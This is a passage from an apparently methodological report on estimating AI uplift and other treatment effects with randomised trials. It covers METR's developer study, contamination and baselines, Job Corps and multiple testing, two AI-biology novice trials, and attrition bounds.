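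The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation with actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made. No developer did the same task both ways, so none had experienced that difference directly. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They may have misjudged the difference because the typing they avoided was easier to notice than the minutes they spent reviewing. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which could feel like working faster.

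These results describe early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their projects extremely well, so they are not evidence that AI slows developers down now. METR (2026) believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, although the data from its follow-up trial are unreliable. The gap between how the developers thought AI affected their speed and the measured effect is a more lasting lesson than the slowdown itself.

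Subtracting that 39-point gap from every later survey isn't justified, because people's errors may change with the tools and differ between occupations. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Questions about the value of their work gave lower medians, from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. In one version, METR asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement.

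The speed-up from AI can differ from the value it adds, partly because the speed-up is measured against the wrong counterfactual. Suppose AI lets a researcher build a chart tool in one hour instead of ten. That looks like a tenfold speed-up, but without AI the researcher might have skipped the tool and spent the hour on other work. The tool's value should then be compared with the value of that other work.

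METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Surveys can still show who uses AI and for what, and suggest where a trial would be worth running. But respondents' answers about what would have happened without AI shouldn't carry much weight until somebody has checked them against an experiment.

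### When the control group finds help elsewhere

Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't stop controls from getting help. They may get a similar service elsewhere (substitution) or use the thing the study withholds (contamination). Both usually shrink the difference between the groups, as do people in the treatment group who never take up what they were offered.

Heckman, Hohmann, Smith and Khoo used data from the National JTPA Study to examine substitution and dropout in classroom training. Some controls found courses elsewhere, and many people offered training left without taking it. A small difference between the groups might therefore mean that training is useless, or that it works and the control group also got plenty of it. Heckman and his co-authors warned that evaluators often conclude that training is useless when the evidence supports only the claim that the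 programme added little to what people could already find.

AI trials are more exposed to this than most, because a control participant with an internet connection can open a chatbot in seconds. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted AI trials with drug trials, in which a control patient probably can't get the drug.

### From the effect of access to the effect of use

If researchers know how many people in each group used AI, they can estimate the effect of using it:

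effect of use = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using AI in the treatment group − share using AI in the control group).

Suppose 90% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use AI, and the treatment group's success rate is 12 percentage points higher. The effect of use is then 12 ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 20 percentage points.

To see why, imagine 100 people in each group. Thirty would use AI whichever group they were in, and ten would not use it in either. These 40 add nothing to the difference between the groups because their AI use is the same in both. The other 60 use AI only if the study gives it to them, so they must account for all 12 extra successes, and 12 out of 60 is 20%.

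The formula requires several assumptions besides random assignment:

- Nobody does the opposite of what the study intends, using AI only when it is forbidden.
- Assignment affects results only through the use of AI. This fails if controls give up early because they resent missing out. Researchers can rarely hide from participants whether they have a chatbot, although they can hide it from the people who grade the work.
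- AI use means the same thing in both groups. Controls who cheat may have a weaker model.

The last assumption can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the treatment group's model has an effect of e and the control group's model has half that effect. The difference between the groups is then 0.90e − 0.30 × 0.5e = 0.75e. If that difference is 12 points, e is 16, so the formula's answer of 20 is too high. If the control group's model has no effect, e is about 13.

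Even when the assumptions hold, the 20 points apply only to the 60 people whose use depended on the study. The 30 who would find AI anyway may be better at using it and gain more. The correction also doesn't make a weak study stronger, because dividing by 0.60 makes both the effect and its margin of error about 1.7 times as large. If use differed by only 10 points between the groups, both would be ten times as large, and a tiny imbalance between the groups could produce a large apparent effect.

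The correction can be applied to METR's trial. The researchers labelled some recordings and found that developers didn't use AI in 16.4% of the cases that allowed it. They also found three instances of cheating in 54 recordings (5.6%). If these rates held throughout the trial, the rate of AI use differed by about 78 percentage points between the two groups, and the 19% slowdown from access to AI implies a slowdown of about 24% from using it. This estimate is rough because the formula applies to differences, and the trial measured a ratio of times.

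The figure to report depends on the decision. An employer considering buying AI licences needs the effect of access, because some staff won't use them. The effect of use is probably more relevant to the risk from a determined attacker who would certainly use the model.

### Choosing the AI baseline

Researchers no longer have an obvious alternative against which to measure uplift. Suppose they ask novices to plan a laboratory procedure under five conditions, and 30% succeed with a developer's new model. The invented figures below show how the uplift from that model depends on the control group.

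| What the control group may use | Control success rate | Uplift | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI of any kind | 10% | 20 points | How much does AI contribute in total? |
| Ordinary internet | 18% | 12 points | What does the model add to a web search? |
| Freely downloadable models | 25% | 5 points | What does the model add to AI that nobody can withdraw? |
| The developer's model from last year | 27% | 3 points | What does the new release add to the old one? |

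A company could truthfully report an uplift of 3 points, and a critic could truthfully report 20.

"No AI" and "ordinary internet" used to be nearly the same condition, but search engines now often use AI themselves. Becker and colleagues banned generative AI from half of their tasks but still allowed search engines, some of which use it internally. Researchers who want a control group without AI now have to remove it deliberately. Such a group can still help them judge AI's overall effect, but few people outside the study will be working that way. An expert in the study by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before AI coding assistants arrived, so a trial of an assistant should specify whether controls keep it.

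When deciding whether to release a model, evaluators can compare it with freely downloadable models, because people would still have those if the new model were withheld. This comparison assumes that people who want to do harm would find and use the free models. A fall in the new model's measured uplift also doesn't mean that people are safer. If a better free model raises the control group's success rate from 25% to 29%, and the success rate with the new model stays at 30%, the uplift falls from 5 points to 1 even though the new model helps people do as much harm as before.

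Comparisons with last year's model have a similar weakness. If five releases in a row each raise the success rate by 4 points, the rate goes from 10% to 30% without any single release looking alarming. One of the interviewed experts called this a "boiling frog" problem. A study with enough resources should therefore use both a fixed baseline, to show the total increase, and a current one, to show what a decision today would change. At the least, researchers should publish each group's success rate so that readers can make other comparisons later.

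### Keeping controls to the rules

Once researchers have chosen a baseline, they have to enforce it. The experts in the study by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending participants restricted laptops or blocking AI websites on the study's network. These measures work best in a supervised room. A participant working at home for several weeks can use AI on a phone, or find a chatbot that isn't well known enough to be on the block list.

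Controls can also benefit from AI without using it themselves, for instance by copying a plan that a chatbot wrote for a classmate in the treatment group. The correction for use can't account for this, but recruiting people from different places or scheduling the groups at different times reduces the risk.

A misuse study may need to reward participants for good results, since real attackers are motivated, but these rewards also give the control group a reason to cheat. Several experts therefore recommended rewarding participants for following the rules as well as monitoring them.

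Another suggestion is an amnesty survey, in which researchers ask participants after the study whether they broke the rules and promise not to penalise them. The correction depends on honest answers. In the earlier example, 30% of controls used AI. If only 10% had admitted it, the formula would have given 12 ÷ 0.80 = 15 points instead of 20.

Excluding people who admit to cheating, as some experts proposed, can bias the estimate more than the cheating does. Suppose 30 of 100 controls cheat because they are unusually determined, and half of those 30 would have succeeded without AI, compared with 10% of the other 70. The control group's true success rate without AI is 22%. Dropping the cheaters lowers it to 10%, which inflates the estimated uplift by 12 points. It is usually better to keep everyone in the main comparison and use the admissions to calculate how much AI use differed between the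 groups.

### Models that change during a study

The treatment can also change while a study is running, as it did when Claude Opus 4 came out during the biology trial. If access raises success by 5 points with the old version and 15 with the new one, and 60% of participants finish before the update, the average effect in the trial will be 9 points, which is not the effect of either version.

The problem is worse if the groups take part at different times. Suppose most of the treatment group participates in spring and most of the control group in autumn, after search engines have added better AI answers. The task is then easier for the control group, so the study understates uplift. Assigning people at random within each week or month avoids this, because every period has its own controls. It also lets researchers estimate the effect separately before and after an update, although each estimate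 will be less precise.

The best protection is a model that doesn't change during the study. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that developers could guarantee this, label every version clearly, or give researchers secure access to an old one. The guarantee also needs to cover safety filters and tools, since adding a filter or web search can change the results as much as changing the model. Researchers who can't get this guarantee should at least record the date and model version for every session.

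Keeping the model version fixed is a drawback in long studies, because by the end of a year-long trial, participants may be using a model that hardly anyone else still uses.

### Phased roll-outs

Companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once. If some teams get it in March and others in June, the June teams can serve as a comparison group until they get it. Suppose the March teams go from 2.0 to 2.4 resolved customer issues per hour between February and April, while the June teams go from 2.1 to 2.2. The estimated effect is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 issues per hour.

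Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used the staggered introduction of an AI assistant at a large customer support operation in this way. The 2023 version of their study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that access to the assistant increased issues resolved per hour by about 14%. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained more, and highly skilled ones gained less.

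The pattern across skill levels suggests that the assistant spread the practices of more capable workers to others. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, cites evidence for this from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. If so, agents without access might also have picked up some of those practices from colleagues who had it, which would make the measured effect too small. This mechanism also means that a company with mostly expert staff shouldn't expect a 14% gain.

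Whether a phased roll-out provides a fair comparison depends on how the order was chosen. The early and late groups may be comparable if the order depends on when engineers can connect each office, but there will be selection bias if managers start with their most enthusiastic teams. Researchers can check for this bias with a placebo test, which looks at whether the early teams were already improving faster before they got the tool. Choosing the order at random is better still, and adds little work if the company was going to stagger the launch anyway.

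Analysts should compare teams that get the tool only with teams that don't have it yet. When the June teams get the tool, the March teams may still be learning to use it. If the June teams improve by 0.3 issues per hour over the summer and the March teams by another 0.1, subtracting the March teams' gain gives an estimate of 0.2, which is too low. In this example, every team has the tool after June, so the design can measure only the first three months of the effect. To measure anything longer, the company would have to keep a randomly chosen group waiting for the tool.

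## How the choice of outcome changes the answer

Even with a fair comparison group, a study can measure only the outcomes someone recorded, for as long as they recorded them. Researchers often have to measure a proxy outcome because the outcome that matters is too slow, rare or dangerous to observe. In the case of Job Corps, a US training programme, researchers followed the same randomly assigned applicants for 20 years, and their estimates of the programme's benefit depended heavily on which records they used and when they looked.

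### Twenty years of Job Corps

Job Corps offers disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 vocational training, schooling and health care, usually while they live at one of its centres. Participants stay for eight months on average, and the programme costs roughly $25,000 per person. In the mid-1990s, evaluators randomly assigned nearly 81,000 eligible applicants, barring a control group of about 6,000 from enrolling for three years. In *National Job Corps Study and Longer-Term Follow-Up Study*, Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell (2006) compared this control group with about 9,400 applicants who could enrol.

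The early results were encouraging. Among applicants who had not finished high school, 42% of the programme group earned an equivalency certificate within four years, compared with 27% of the controls. About 38% of the programme group gained a vocational certificate, compared with 15% of the controls. The programme group also had a lower arrest rate (29% against 33%). In the fourth year, the programme group told interviewers they earned an average of $211 a week, while the controls reported $195.

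The size of the earnings gain depended on the data source. For 1998, the interviews showed a gain of $972 per eligible applicant, or 10.4%, while employers' reports to the government showed a gain of $222, or 4.0%. Both figures are intention-to-treat effects from the same experiment.

One reason is that official records miss cash jobs, while people overstate their hours in interviews. Earnings were about 75% higher in the interviews than in the records. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the records had missed the same share of everybody's earnings, the percentage gain would have been the same in both sources. According to the records, the people who completed the interviews had also benefited more than those who did not. *Do Administrative Records and Survey Data Yield Similar Impact Estimates on Earnings?* (Schochet, 2014) concludes that it is difficult to say which source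 is more accurate.

The interviews stopped after four years, but the employers' reports continued. From 1999 to 2004, the yearly difference between the groups ranged from −$18 to $79 and was never statistically significant. Without those records, an analyst would have seen a gain of about $1,150 a year per participant and might have assumed it would last. Even if it had, covering the $25,000 would have taken more than 20 years. Schochet and colleagues concluded that, for participants as a whole, the programme's benefits to society were smaller than its costs.

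*National Job Corps Study* (Schochet, 2018) used tax records to extend the comparison to 2015, when the applicants were 36 to 44. In that year, 64.1% of the programme group and 64.0% of the controls had a job with an employer. Average earnings were $16,589 and $16,314 respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain. The results seemed to vary more by age. The table shows the estimated effect of taking part on employment, in percentage points.

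| Age at application | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 16 to 17 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| 18 to 19 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −2.3 |
| 20 to 24 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

### The dispute over the older students

The journal article *Long‐Run Labor Market Effects of the Job Corps Program* (Schochet, 2021) presented these results. Its abstract described the oldest group's gains and called the study the first to establish that a national programme for such young people could have long-term labour market benefits. The abstract did not mention the lack of an effect on the full sample or the losses among those aged 18 to 19.

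The evidence-based policy team at the foundation Arnold Ventures praised the experiment on its website, Straight Talk on Evidence, but criticised the abstract. The oldest group's employment gain had a p-value of 0.08, above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. This means that a programme with no effect would produce a difference at least that large 8% of the time. The critics' main complaint was that the study had tested many effects and the abstract had selected the favourable ones.

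If a programme has no effect on anything, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false positive. For k independent tests,

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

With the eight main tests for each year (employment and earnings, for everyone and for three age groups), the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. Straight Talk on Evidence counted 68 tests of long-term effects, and with that many, at least one false positive would be almost certain. A programme with no effect would produce 3.4 significant results on average, and the study had four, two good and two bad.

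The tests were not independent, because they used the same people. The expected number of false positives is still 3.4, but they tend to cluster. Suppose the random draw put slightly more employable people in the oldest programme group. That group would do better in 2013, 2014 and 2015, and would probably claim fewer disability benefits too. Three years of 4.2-point gains are therefore much weaker evidence than three separate experiments with the same result.

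The critics corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/m. The largest p-value that falls within its limit counts as significant, as do all smaller ones. In 2013 the smallest of the eight p-values was about 0.02, for the employment loss among those aged 18 to 19, and its limit was 0.05 × 1/8 ≈ 0.006. The next was 0.08, for the oldest group, with a limit of 0.0125. Both exceeded their limits, so neither the employment loss nor the oldest group's gain counted as significant after the correction.

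Schochet replied that a standard designed for drug approval doesn't suit every social programme. Stricter tests produce fewer false positives but miss more real effects, and the oldest group had only 4,180 people. He also pointed to supporting evidence, including higher earnings in nearly every year and benefits that exceeded costs for this group. The effects differed significantly between the three age groups in 2013 and 2014, which also supports his argument.

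But he had chosen to split the results by age because age had mattered most in earlier rounds of the study, and those rounds followed the same people, so a chance difference in the original draw would have affected all of them. The critics were right that the abstract gave busy readers the wrong impression. Schochet was right that the corrected test could easily have missed a real gain of 4 points. The older students may well have benefited, but only a study of new applicants could settle that.

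Researchers are still finding subgroups that benefited in this experiment. CLEAR, the US Labor Department's clearinghouse for such research, gave its high evidence rating to a later analysis that found gains in education, employment and earnings among participants with medical limitations. The rating means CLEAR is confident that Job Corps caused these gains. A reader would also need to know how many other subgroups researchers had tested to judge how likely the gains are to be due to chance.

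### What pre-registration fixes

Pre-registration lets readers count the outcomes, subgroups and statistical tests that researchers planned to use. Before seeing any results, researchers publish a plan that lists them and says which result is the main one. They then can't quietly promote whichever outcome looks best. They can still change the plan, but readers can see the changes and judge whether the researchers already knew the results when they made them.

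Schochet had chosen his main outcomes and age groups in advance, in a design report that the Labor Department did not publish. Publishing it would have made his choices easier to check, but would not have settled the dispute over whether to correct for multiple tests and what to put in the abstract. Pre-registration also does not ensure that the chosen outcomes are worth measuring.

### Two studies of AI and biology

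Two 2026 studies measured how much AI helps novices with biology that could be misused, and their headline results are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants worked on computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues), a trial run by the research organisation Active Site, 153 novices did practical work in a laboratory. AI made no significant difference to how many of them completed the main set of tasks.

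| | Computer-based study | Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57, in groups of 10 and 47 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on a task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Assignment to AI | Alternating for 10 people, random for 47 | Random |
| Main outcome | Accuracy of answers | Completion of three laboratory tasks |
| Result without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Result with AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |

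The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a rise in accuracy from 5% to 17% multiplies the odds by about 3.9 but the success rate by 3.4. The difference between the two ratios is small here and grows as success becomes more common. If half of the controls had succeeded, the same odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a success rate of 81% with AI, or 1.6 times the controls' rate.

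The computer-based study also had a weaker design. Ten people without a science background answered most of the questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but ten people provide weak evidence about novices in general. They could also have treated the two conditions differently, because the order was predictable and they picked tasks from a shared list. The other 47 participants, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding or multi-step task each and were randomly assigned to do it with or without AI.

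These weaknesses probably don't explain the whole effect. AI users did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, and on one virology benchmark their average score was 0.277, compared with 0.051 without AI. Task-picking alone seems unlikely to produce gaps that large.

### What the laboratory trial found

The Active Site trial used harmless materials to model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 people AI and internet access and 76 people internet access alone. Before the trial, they registered completing three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

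That interval is wide, but it is hard to reconcile with the computer-based result. If AI had multiplied the odds of completion by 4.16, about 17 people in the AI group would have finished instead of the four who did.

The AI group did better on the intermediate outcomes, most clearly in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. With AI, 53 of 77 people succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 without it (55.3%; p = 0.059 for the difference). The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025).

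The second p-value deserves less weight because AI may have influenced who kept attending. The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would roughly double both p-values. Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each task reflects a different skill. Four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

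Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step. People must pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a small early lead can reappear at many steps. If the steps were instead independent coin flips, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about 1 in 180,000. The researchers' statistical model accounts for the dependence between steps and estimates an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

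Finally, they pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the registered result. The best estimate is a modest benefit, but the range also includes a small harm and a more than twofold gain.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains why results for the single tasks and the full sequence can differ in direction. The chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so few people complete them all. With only nine successes in total, one or two lucky people can change the result substantially. But if AI made success at each of three independent tasks 1.2 times as likely, it would make completing all three 1.2³ ≈ 1.7 times as likely. AI may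 therefore have a larger true effect on the full sequence, but its effect on single tasks is much easier to measure precisely.

### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the models are unlikely to explain the gap, because both studies used systems from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Safety filters don't explain it either, because the laboratory participants used models without them, which should have made AI more helpful in that study.

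A more likely reason is that a model can do a computer-based task by itself. On one of the benchmarks, models working alone scored 0.605, while novices using models scored 0.422, so many participants would have done better by copying the model's answer. Copying an answer isn't enough in a laboratory, because a person still has to handle the cells. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if they needed to see how the procedures are done.

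Time may also matter, because the laboratory controls had about 150 hours to find information and learn from mistakes, which gave them a chance to catch up. On one benchmark, participants in both conditions received the key scientific paper for the task, and the advantage of AI disappeared, with scores of 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. This is weak evidence that finding information was a large part of AI's contribution, because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

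The studies differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. A trial that gave the same participants a written test and a practical task would be more informative. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking of any experiment what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. The computer-based study supports the claim that AI greatly improved novices' answers to hard biology questions, but it doesn't show that they could have put those answers into practice.

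### Wrong advice in the transcripts

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, used the participants' conversations and notebooks to trace the Active Site result to a cause other than tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is the know-how that comes only from practice, and many people took the result as evidence that a novice without it will fail at the bench even when AI explains the procedure perfectly.

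One task in the trial required participants to choose suitable materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer, and then carry out the work. According to the trial's original records, 56 people in the AI group chose the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, so nearly four in five appeared to have failed at the practical work. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, of which only some were right. Their notebooks showed that just 29 people had used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original records.

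The models often gave incorrect advice. METR (2026) had already asked how researchers could find such errors in hundreds of pages of transcripts. The original records show that a convenient measure can easily hide these errors.

The 41% doesn't isolate practical skill, because the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Failures caused by bad advice also don't establish that AI had a negative effect, because the advice may have been no worse than what people could find online. To find out, researchers would need to examine the control group's notebooks in the same way. Hong and colleagues reported that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but that measure probably had the same flaw.

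Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they suggest that future trials could find more uplift. This is a good reason not to use the 2025 result to estimate what current models can do, but better advice is still a proxy outcome. It changes what happens in a laboratory only if a novice asks for it, recognises that it applies, follows it correctly and completes the rest of the work.

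A rough calculation shows how much depends on those later steps. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials. If better advice had led all of them to a workable choice, and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. If the 31 people who had originally chosen badly had succeeded at the practical work only half as often, there would have been about 18. Either number would be a substantial gain on this task, but many of those people could still have failed another task.

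### What people can do once AI is gone

Participants in both biology studies kept their AI until the end. The sign of the effect can change if the outcome is instead how well people perform after losing access to AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some had an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI did better while they had it, but afterwards they solved 57% of the problems, compared with 74% for the controls. They also skipped more, 20% against 11%, although a wrong answer carried no penalty.

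Part of that 17-point gap may be an artefact. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the AI group could pass this check by asking the assistant. The check removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI, which left more weak students in the AI group. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues based the exclusions on a short test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 6 points, 71% against 77%. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI also did worse after losing it than people who had never had it.

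In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers did worst afterwards, solving 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the controls. This fits the idea that people learn less when something else solves the problems for them. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the result doesn't prove that asking for hints is harmless.

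Longer trials in schools and universities mostly agree. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved the students' performance in mathematics practice by 48%, but they then scored 17% lower than the controls in an exam without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version designed to act as a tutor partly avoided this harm, and that Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. But a trial by Kestin and colleagues, which Hong and colleagues cite, found that an AI tutor whose design was based on research into teaching produced better results than active learning in class. The effect on learning therefore seems to depend on whether the system makes students do the thinking themselves.

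These results also raise a problem for studies in which the same people alternate between working with and without AI, as ten participants did in the computer-based biology study. If people make less effort just after losing AI, their unassisted scores will be lower than those of people who never had it, and the study's estimate of uplift will be too high. The estimate could also be too low if people learned something from the AI and used it in the next task without AI. The design can't separate these two effects.

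Which outcome to measure depends on whether people will continue to have access to the AI. An accountant whose employer provides AI every day needs to do good work with it, while a doctor who has to spot the system's mistakes needs some skill without it. Someone planning an attack would normally keep using the model, so assisted performance is the natural way to measure that risk. If a developer can detect such people and close their accounts, what they learned before losing access also matters.

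### Time saved and the quality of the work

Time is a popular outcome because it is easy to measure, but finishing sooner is only valuable if the work is good enough. In the Active Site trial, people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the controls but requested the right materials at about the same rate. Someone who measured only speed would have concluded that AI clearly helped.

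Errors can cancel the time AI saves. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write, 5% of reports contain a serious mistake, and each mistake takes 100 hours to repair. The expected total time per report is 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15 hours. If AI cuts the writing time to six hours but raises the error rate to 10%, the expected total is 6 + 0.10 × 100 = 16 hours, an hour more than without AI, even though writing time fell by 40%. If the error rate had stayed at 5%, the total would have fallen to 11 hours.

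People's ratings of their own work are an unreliable measure of its quality. In the computer-based biology study, when participants said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the controls. AI also made people more confident overall, so a user satisfaction survey would have exaggerated its benefits.

A study is more convincing if independent graders judge the work without knowing who used AI, and if it counts the time spent on later corrections. It should also record what people do with the hours they save, since time savings like those of the Danish chatbot users may not show up in any later outcome.

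### When a proxy can stand in for the real outcome

The link between a proxy and the outcome that matters can be written as

effect on the real outcome = effect on the proxy × change in the real outcome per unit of the proxy + effect through other routes.

A proxy works well when the multiplier is known and the last term is close to zero. Researchers usually estimate the multiplier from a correlation, which can be badly misleading. Job Corps, for example, rated its centres partly on how well their students did afterwards, but the ratings mostly reflected who had enrolled. Students from the highly rated centres had better outcomes, but so did comparable members of the control group, who had never attended. According to the interviews, taking part raised 1998 earnings by $1,578 at the best-rated centres, $1,304 at the middle ones and $1,823 at the worst-rated, and these effects did not differ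 significantly.

The last term causes trouble in education. Practice scores normally predict exam scores because students who practise well have usually learned something. Unrestricted AI raised practice scores but reduced the effort that produces learning, so the effect through the other route was negative and outweighed any benefit from the extra correct answers. A proxy that has worked for years can fail as soon as a new intervention changes how people do well on it.

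The multiplier also has to hold over time. Job Corps graduates had more certificates and, for a while, higher earnings, but the average earnings gain disappeared within a few years. People who have a reason to improve the proxy may also find ways to do so without changing the real outcome, as training centres do when they choose the applicants who are easiest to place.

The best evidence for a proxy is a set of earlier trials in which larger effects on the proxy went with larger effects on the real outcome. Job training research has enough long follow-ups to look for this pattern, but research on AI and biology doesn't, and nobody can run a trial with a real attack as its outcome. Even the Active Site tasks are proxies, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project.

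A proxy is more useful for ruling out success on a whole process when it measures a step that nobody can avoid. The share of people who complete the process can't be larger than the share who complete any necessary step, so a very low success rate on one step is strong evidence of a low success rate overall. A high rate is much weaker evidence of overall success, because people may fail at another step. In the AI group of the Active Site trial, 12 people finished the task that Rodriguez and colleagues examined. Nobody else in that group could have completed the core sequence, and four of the 12 did. That limit applies to novices with 2025 models, and a real attacker might get past the step by buying the product or finding a skilled partner.

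## When people and tasks drop out

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start, but researchers compare them later, using the results they have collected. Attrition is the loss of participants or results in between. It biases the comparison only if it is related both to the group people are in and to how well they would have done.

Suppose a trial gives AI to 100 people and withholds it from another 100. AI makes no difference, and 40 people in each group succeed. The table shows what the researchers would find if they lost some of the results.

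| Results lost | Success rate with AI | Success rate without AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 controls, chosen by chance | 40 of 100 (40%) | 28 of 70 (40%) | None |
| 30 people who failed, from each group | 40 of 70 (57%) | 40 of 70 (57%) | None |
| 30 controls who failed | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 70 (57%) | −17 points |
| 30 people who succeeded with AI, 30 controls who failed | 10 of 70 (14%) | 40 of 70 (57%) | −43 points |

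Losing 30 controls by chance makes the trial less precise but doesn't bias it. If the same kind of person leaves both groups, the comparison is still fair for those who remain. Losing only controls who failed makes a useless tool look harmful. Equal rates of loss don't guarantee a fair comparison. In the last row, both groups lose 30% and the comparison is still unfair.

Researchers can cause this problem themselves. Liu and colleagues did so in their first fractions experiment when they excluded low scorers after AI had already helped one group.

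One way to protect a trial against dropout is to choose an outcome that can be measured for everyone. A trial that measures whether people finished within eight weeks can count those who gave up as failures, but they have no result if it measures how long successful participants took. The Active Site trial counted them as failures, so its main result covers all 153 participants.

### Staying out before assignment

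People can also decline to join a study before groups are assigned because of the effect they expect the treatment to have. This selective participation leaves the comparison between groups valid, since participants are still assigned at random, but the result then describes only the kind of people who were willing to take part.

The job training programme Job Corps benefited both the students who lived at its centres and those who commuted from home. McConnell and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that commuting would work for the students who chose to live there. Similarly, a trial among people willing to work without AI may provide little evidence about people who refuse to.

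Selective participation is also harder to detect than dropout, because a researcher can count the controls who never returned for the final test but usually has no list of the people who ignored the invitation. Most of the people a study was meant to describe can therefore be missing even when it has results for every participant.

### Lee's trimming bounds

When people leave after assignment, researchers can sometimes calculate how much difference the missing results could make. The economist David Lee developed a method for this that gives a lower and an upper bound on the effect instead of a single estimate, and he applied it to Job Corps in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008).

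Suppose researchers have results for 90% of the treatment group and 72% of the controls. The method assumes that assignment moves people's staying in one direction only. Here, that means treatment leads some people to stay who would otherwise have left, but never leads anyone to leave who would otherwise have stayed. Of 100 treated people, 72 would then have provided a result in either group, and 18 did so only because of the treatment. The 18 have no counterparts among the controls' results, so the researchers need to remove them. They make up this share of the treatment group's results:

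share to trim = (0.90 − 0.72) ÷ 0.90 = 20%.

Nobody knows which 18 people they are, but we can still find the range in which the average of the other 72 must lie. Removing the 18 highest scorers gives the lowest possible average, and removing the 18 lowest scorers gives the highest.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the 90 treated people have ten different scores, with nine people on each: 42, 46, 54, 55, 58, 61, 64, 68, 72 and 80. The 72 controls have eight, again with nine people on each: 40, 45, 50, 53, 56, 59, 62 and 67. The calculation then has three steps:

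1. Compare everyone with a result. The averages are 60 and 54, a difference of 6 points.
2. Remove the top 20% of the treatment group, who scored 72 and 80. Its average falls to 56, and the difference to 2 points.
3. Put them back and remove the bottom 20%, who scored 42 and 46. The average rises to 64, and the difference to 10 points.

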